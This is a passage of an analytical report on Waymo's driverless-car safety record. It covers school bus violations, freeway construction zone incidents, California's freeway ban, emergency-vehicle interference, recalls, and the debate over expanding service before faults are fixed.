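| Hitting a child near a school | One | Reported the crash to NHTSA the same day | NHTSA opened an investigation, outcome unclear |
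| Obstructing emergency crews | "Multiple instances" across the industry | Some changes as part of the construction zone recall | NHTSA asked for meetings in July 2026, outcome unclear |

### School buses

On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta came to a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reports that the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and down its left side. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17. The agency thought similar incidents were very likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

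Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains why some of its cars stopped for school buses and then drove on. Waymo had designed its software to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. An August 2025 release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the way, and the car drove on. Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October and updated the cars between November 5 and 17. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

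Schools reported a higher total than Waymo did. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story, reported 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. The higher total doesn't necessarily contradict Waymo's, since a violation may not lead to a citation and some may have had other causes.

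*Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures* (Wessling, 2025) reported that five of the 19 Austin incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated the software. The school district asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when buses pick up and drop off students. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had done so or planned to. Waymo refused to suspend service and said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

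The violations continued after the update. The NTSB, the federal accident investigator, is examining incidents in Austin on January 12 and 14, 2026, about two months later. It also documented the case in which a remote agent gave a Waymo wrong information about a school bus. A software update that stops cars from moving too soon may not help if a remote agent tells the car it can go.

In November 2026, NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened a recall query, a review of whether a recall fixed the problem. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post that quotes the agency's filing, dates the query to November 6 and notes the total number of incidents isn't public.

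That finding is serious, but it doesn't prove the update had no effect. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, and the period since is much longer. If Waymo's cars had committed 20 violations in those two months and 30 over the next six months of school, most would have come after the fix, even though the monthly rate had halved. Still, an update that worked should have brought the number close to zero.

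Waymo says it has received no citations since March. Later changes may have helped, but schools close for much of the summer, and a citation depends on someone recording the violation.

### Freeway construction zones

Waymo's cars entered closed freeway construction zones in Phoenix once on April 11, 2026, and five times on April 19. They failed to recognize ramp-closure signs and drove past them. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with construction under way.

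Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two explanations: the software sometimes failed to recognize a construction zone, and it sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving after the Phoenix incidents, then again on May 19. Quartz (2026) quoted the company as saying it had done so voluntarily and notified regulators itself.

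By June 29, Waymo had updated all its driverless cars to recognize construction zones better and to slow down when they might be in one. It also changed its procedures to keep cars away from planned closures and to let remote staff help more when a car entered one anyway.

Waymo told NHTSA that it began resuming freeway operations on June 25, but Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported the return on July 29. The June date may refer to trips without public riders.

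On November 5, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were running a traffic break, in which officers drive slowly across the lanes to hold back traffic. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to slow it down.

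### California's freeway restriction

California's DMV responded on November 11 by barring Waymo from carrying passengers or testing without a driver on any freeway in the state. The order became public on November 17, so some coverage makes it seem that the restriction began then. Waymo can still operate on surface streets, and it has continued freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel.

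The California DMV found that Waymo's driverless freeway operations "pose an imminent hazard to public safety", citing repeated entries into zones where people were working, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*) that the incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective actions.

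Before the department decides whether to lift the restriction and let freeway trips resume, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain. The department has set no date for that decision, and as of December 5 there was no clear sign that it had lifted the restriction.

Waymo said the Route 101 incidents caused no injuries or collisions and that it was working with the DMV to resume freeway service. It also paused driverless freeway trips in its other markets while it reviewed its performance. According to Potter, Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". The construction zone incidents with known dates occurred on only four days in seven months, but they involved 16 cars in two states. The last three cars entered a closed zone after an update that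 was supposed to prevent it.

Waymo's crash record doesn't answer the department's concern, because its comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways.

The order changed little for riders in San Diego. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, listed the five areas where Waymo had offered freeway trips: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. San Diego, Denver, Tampa and Las Vegas weren't among them, so riders there were already traveling on surface streets.

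The restriction does delay any improvement. A trip from downtown San Diego to La Jolla, for example, would be much more convenient on Interstate 5, but Waymo can't offer that route without a driver until the department is satisfied, even if it has no trouble with construction zones in San Diego.

The June recall covered only cars with fifth-generation equipment, because Waymo said its other cars weren't capable of driverless freeway trips. The Ojai has sixth-generation equipment, so Waymo probably had more work to do before Denver's riders could use freeways, whatever happened in California.

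It is unclear whether any other state issued a similar order. Waymo's nationwide pause made such an order less urgent. California could act within six days because its DMV controls where driverless cars may operate. Regulators in Nevada and Colorado have less power over the cars themselves, so they would find it harder to issue a similar order.

### Emergency vehicles

On July 8, 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to every developer of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes and blocked ambulances and firefighters. Some hadn't recognized flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones. The agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'".

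The letter names no company and gives no number of cases. According to The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*, the details pointed toward Waymo. That is plausible because Waymo has by far the largest fleet, but it doesn't show that Waymo's cars obstruct emergency crews more often per mile than a competitor's.

NHTSA said it would schedule meetings by the end of July to hear the companies' solutions; The Next Web's headline wrongly gave that date as the deadline for a fix. The letter was a request backed by a threat of enforcement, and it did not order a recall. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers* describes the letter as a "call to action" and says the agency has started to develop performance standards for automated vehicles. Those standards could eventually include a test for emergency scenes. It is unclear what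 the companies promised at the meetings.

Waymo's construction zone update had already improved how its cars respond to emergency vehicles in possible construction zones. The traffic break on Interstate 280 four months later suggests that the software could still mishandle police cars on a freeway.

This problem is difficult partly because the right response varies. A car should move out of the way of an ambulance coming up behind it, stay stopped for a school bus with flashing lights, and keep out of a street where firefighters have laid hoses. The school bus fault came from a feature meant to move Waymos out of the way of other vehicles. If Waymo makes its cars quicker to clear a path for ambulances, it will need to check that the change doesn't also make them more likely to pass a stopped school bus.

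Local officials' powers differ by state when the software makes a mistake. Sierra Daily News reported that California's new rules require companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. Emergency officials can also electronically close an area to driverless cars. Cars already inside must leave, and a violation can lead to the restriction or suspension of the company's permit. Police can also cite the company for moving violations. San Diego officials therefore have clearer powers than those in Denver, where the State Patrol says it can't issue a citation to a driverless car. Nevada requires Waymo to provide a 24-hour emergency contact.

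Reaching Waymo quickly helps only if someone can then move the car. During the Austin shooting, the officer was already in contact with Waymo for the longest part of the delay, so a rule requiring Waymo to answer calls quickly wouldn't have shortened that part.

### A flooded road, a child and a roadside barrier

On April 20, 2026, an unoccupied Waymo detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph speed limit, slowed down and drove into it. Transport Topics reported that this happened in San Antonio. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the fault as slowing but not stopping for water that may be too deep to cross, which can make a car lose control.

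Waymo responded the same day with interim measures, changing its maps and keeping cars away from higher-speed roads when flooding was more likely. NHTSA wrote in May that the final remedy was still under development.

This recall matters more to the four new cities than the freeway recall because it covers both the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's equipment. Tampa has frequent heavy rain, and summer storms can flood streets in Las Vegas within minutes. If Waymo still relies on the interim measures, riders there may lose service during bad storms, which would be inconvenient but much safer than driving into deep water.

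Unlike the other cases, the child's injury involved a crash, so it should appear in the crash statistics. According to NHTSA, a driverless Waymo hit a child within two blocks of an elementary school in Santa Monica during morning drop-off on January 23, 2026. Waymo reported that the child had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV and had minor injuries. A careful human driver might have hit the child too, but would have had good reason to go especially slowly with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked cars nearby. It is hard to say whether the software was at fault without knowing the car's speed and how far away the child was when they became visible.

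An older recall concerned collisions with fixed objects. NHTSA acknowledged it in May 2025 in *Software May Cause Vehicle to Hit Roadway Barrier*. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covered 1,212 vehicles with software from before November 7, 2024. A newer release had been available for six months when Waymo filed the recall.

### Incidents in the four new cities

There is little public evidence about how often Waymos have obstructed traffic or emergency crews in Denver, San Diego, Tampa and Las Vegas since September. The most relevant problem before the launch was that some cars had trouble with construction on Colfax Avenue in Denver.

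It is also unclear what firefighters, paramedics and police in the four cities think of the service now that it is open. Information from before the launches is mostly about training. Tampa's first responders had received it, but Denver's firefighters were still waiting for it in August.

A lack of published incidents would be weak evidence that everything was going well. NHTSA's reporting order and Nevada's required reports cover only crashes, so neither requires Waymo to report a car that blocks a fire engine without a collision. Fire departments and emergency dispatchers could provide better evidence by recording each obstruction, how long it lasted and whether it delayed help. They would need the same definition in every city, because a department that logs every ten-second delay would seem to have a worse problem than one that logs only serious cases.

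### How much an incident can prove

One well-documented incident is enough to show that a type of failure exists. For example, there is video of a Waymo driving around a stopped school bus, so no statistical study is needed to establish that this can happen. An incident may also help reveal the cause, as the Atlanta case did.

Waymo received 12 school bus citations between September 25 and November 14, 2025, or roughly one for every 1.2 million miles at two million miles a week. That rate doesn't show how often its vehicles pass school buses improperly when they encounter them, because most of those miles were nowhere near a stopped school bus. A useful rate would be the number of violations per 1,000 encounters with a bus that had its lights flashing, alongside the same rate for human drivers. Waymo's Safety Board reviewed information about how often people pass school buses improperly,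 but Waymo gave no figures in the recall report.

Counts can also mislead because Waymos with the same software and map are likely to make the same mistake at the same place. Human drivers vary more, so one may correctly read a line of cones that another misread. The seven Waymos that made the same mistake in a Bay Area construction zone on May 18 may therefore represent one error rather than seven. But one error can put several cars in front of the same road crew or fire engine, and this becomes more likely as the fleet grows.

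A car that rarely crashes can still cause trouble. When a Waymo's software is unsure what to do, stopping is often the safest choice for the car because it is unlikely to hit anyone while stationary, but it may block the only open lane. Crash statistics would not capture the delay to an ambulance stuck behind it.

The school bus and construction zone cases don't fit that explanation, since the cars kept going when they should have stopped or stayed out. The cars didn't cause a collision in any of the cases Waymo described. That may be partly luck. It may also be because the sensors still detected people and the cars would have braked for them, as Waymo argued about school buses. That argument is reasonable, but a child who sees a car start moving may run or fall, and traffic law requires drivers to wait so that nobody has to depend on a last-second stop.

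### Expanding now or fixing the faults first

The case for expanding now depends mainly on the crash record. Over 271 million miles, Waymo had about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than its benchmark for human drivers. If regulators had stopped the entire service until Waymo could handle every school bus and construction zone, more people would probably have been hurt in ordinary crashes.

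That argument is weaker for the four new cities because their fleets are so small that a short delay would have led to only a few more injury crashes. If each city had 50 cars and each car drove 1,300 miles a week, they would drive a total of about 260,000 miles a week. At Waymo's average rate, they would prevent fewer than one injury crash a week, or about ten over three months. The real number would be lower, because some of the miles are driven empty and some passengers would otherwise have walked or taken a bus.

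Waymo can also fix faults quickly. In both the school bus and construction zone recalls, it finished updating every affected car within two weeks of starting. Some faults appear only after a great deal of driving, so a company that waited to find them all might never launch.

The case for fixing the faults first is that quick updates haven't always worked. Violations around school buses continued after the November 2025 update, and cars entered another construction zone after the June 2026 update. The people most at risk are students and road workers, who didn't choose to take part and get none of the convenience. Waymo has also never reported a rare but terrible accident of this kind, so the injury figures can't be used to estimate the risk of one or rule it out.

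If Waymo's fleet grows to 20,000 cars and each one obstructs emergency crews as often as today's cars do, there will be about five times as many obstructions. Crews in the new cities will also have less experience moving a stuck Waymo than crews in San Francisco or Phoenix.

A company can restrict part of its service without stopping all of it. The freeway pause keeps Waymos away from workers on closed freeway lanes while more than 500,000 weekly trips continue on surface streets. The flood restrictions are similarly limited. Austin's schools asked for another limited measure, keeping the cars off the road during bus hours. Waymo's refusal was easier to defend in December 2025, when it believed its update had solved the problem, than after the incidents in January. A pause during those hours in the affected districts would have reduced the number of trips, but it would have protected students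 while Waymo found out whether the fix worked.
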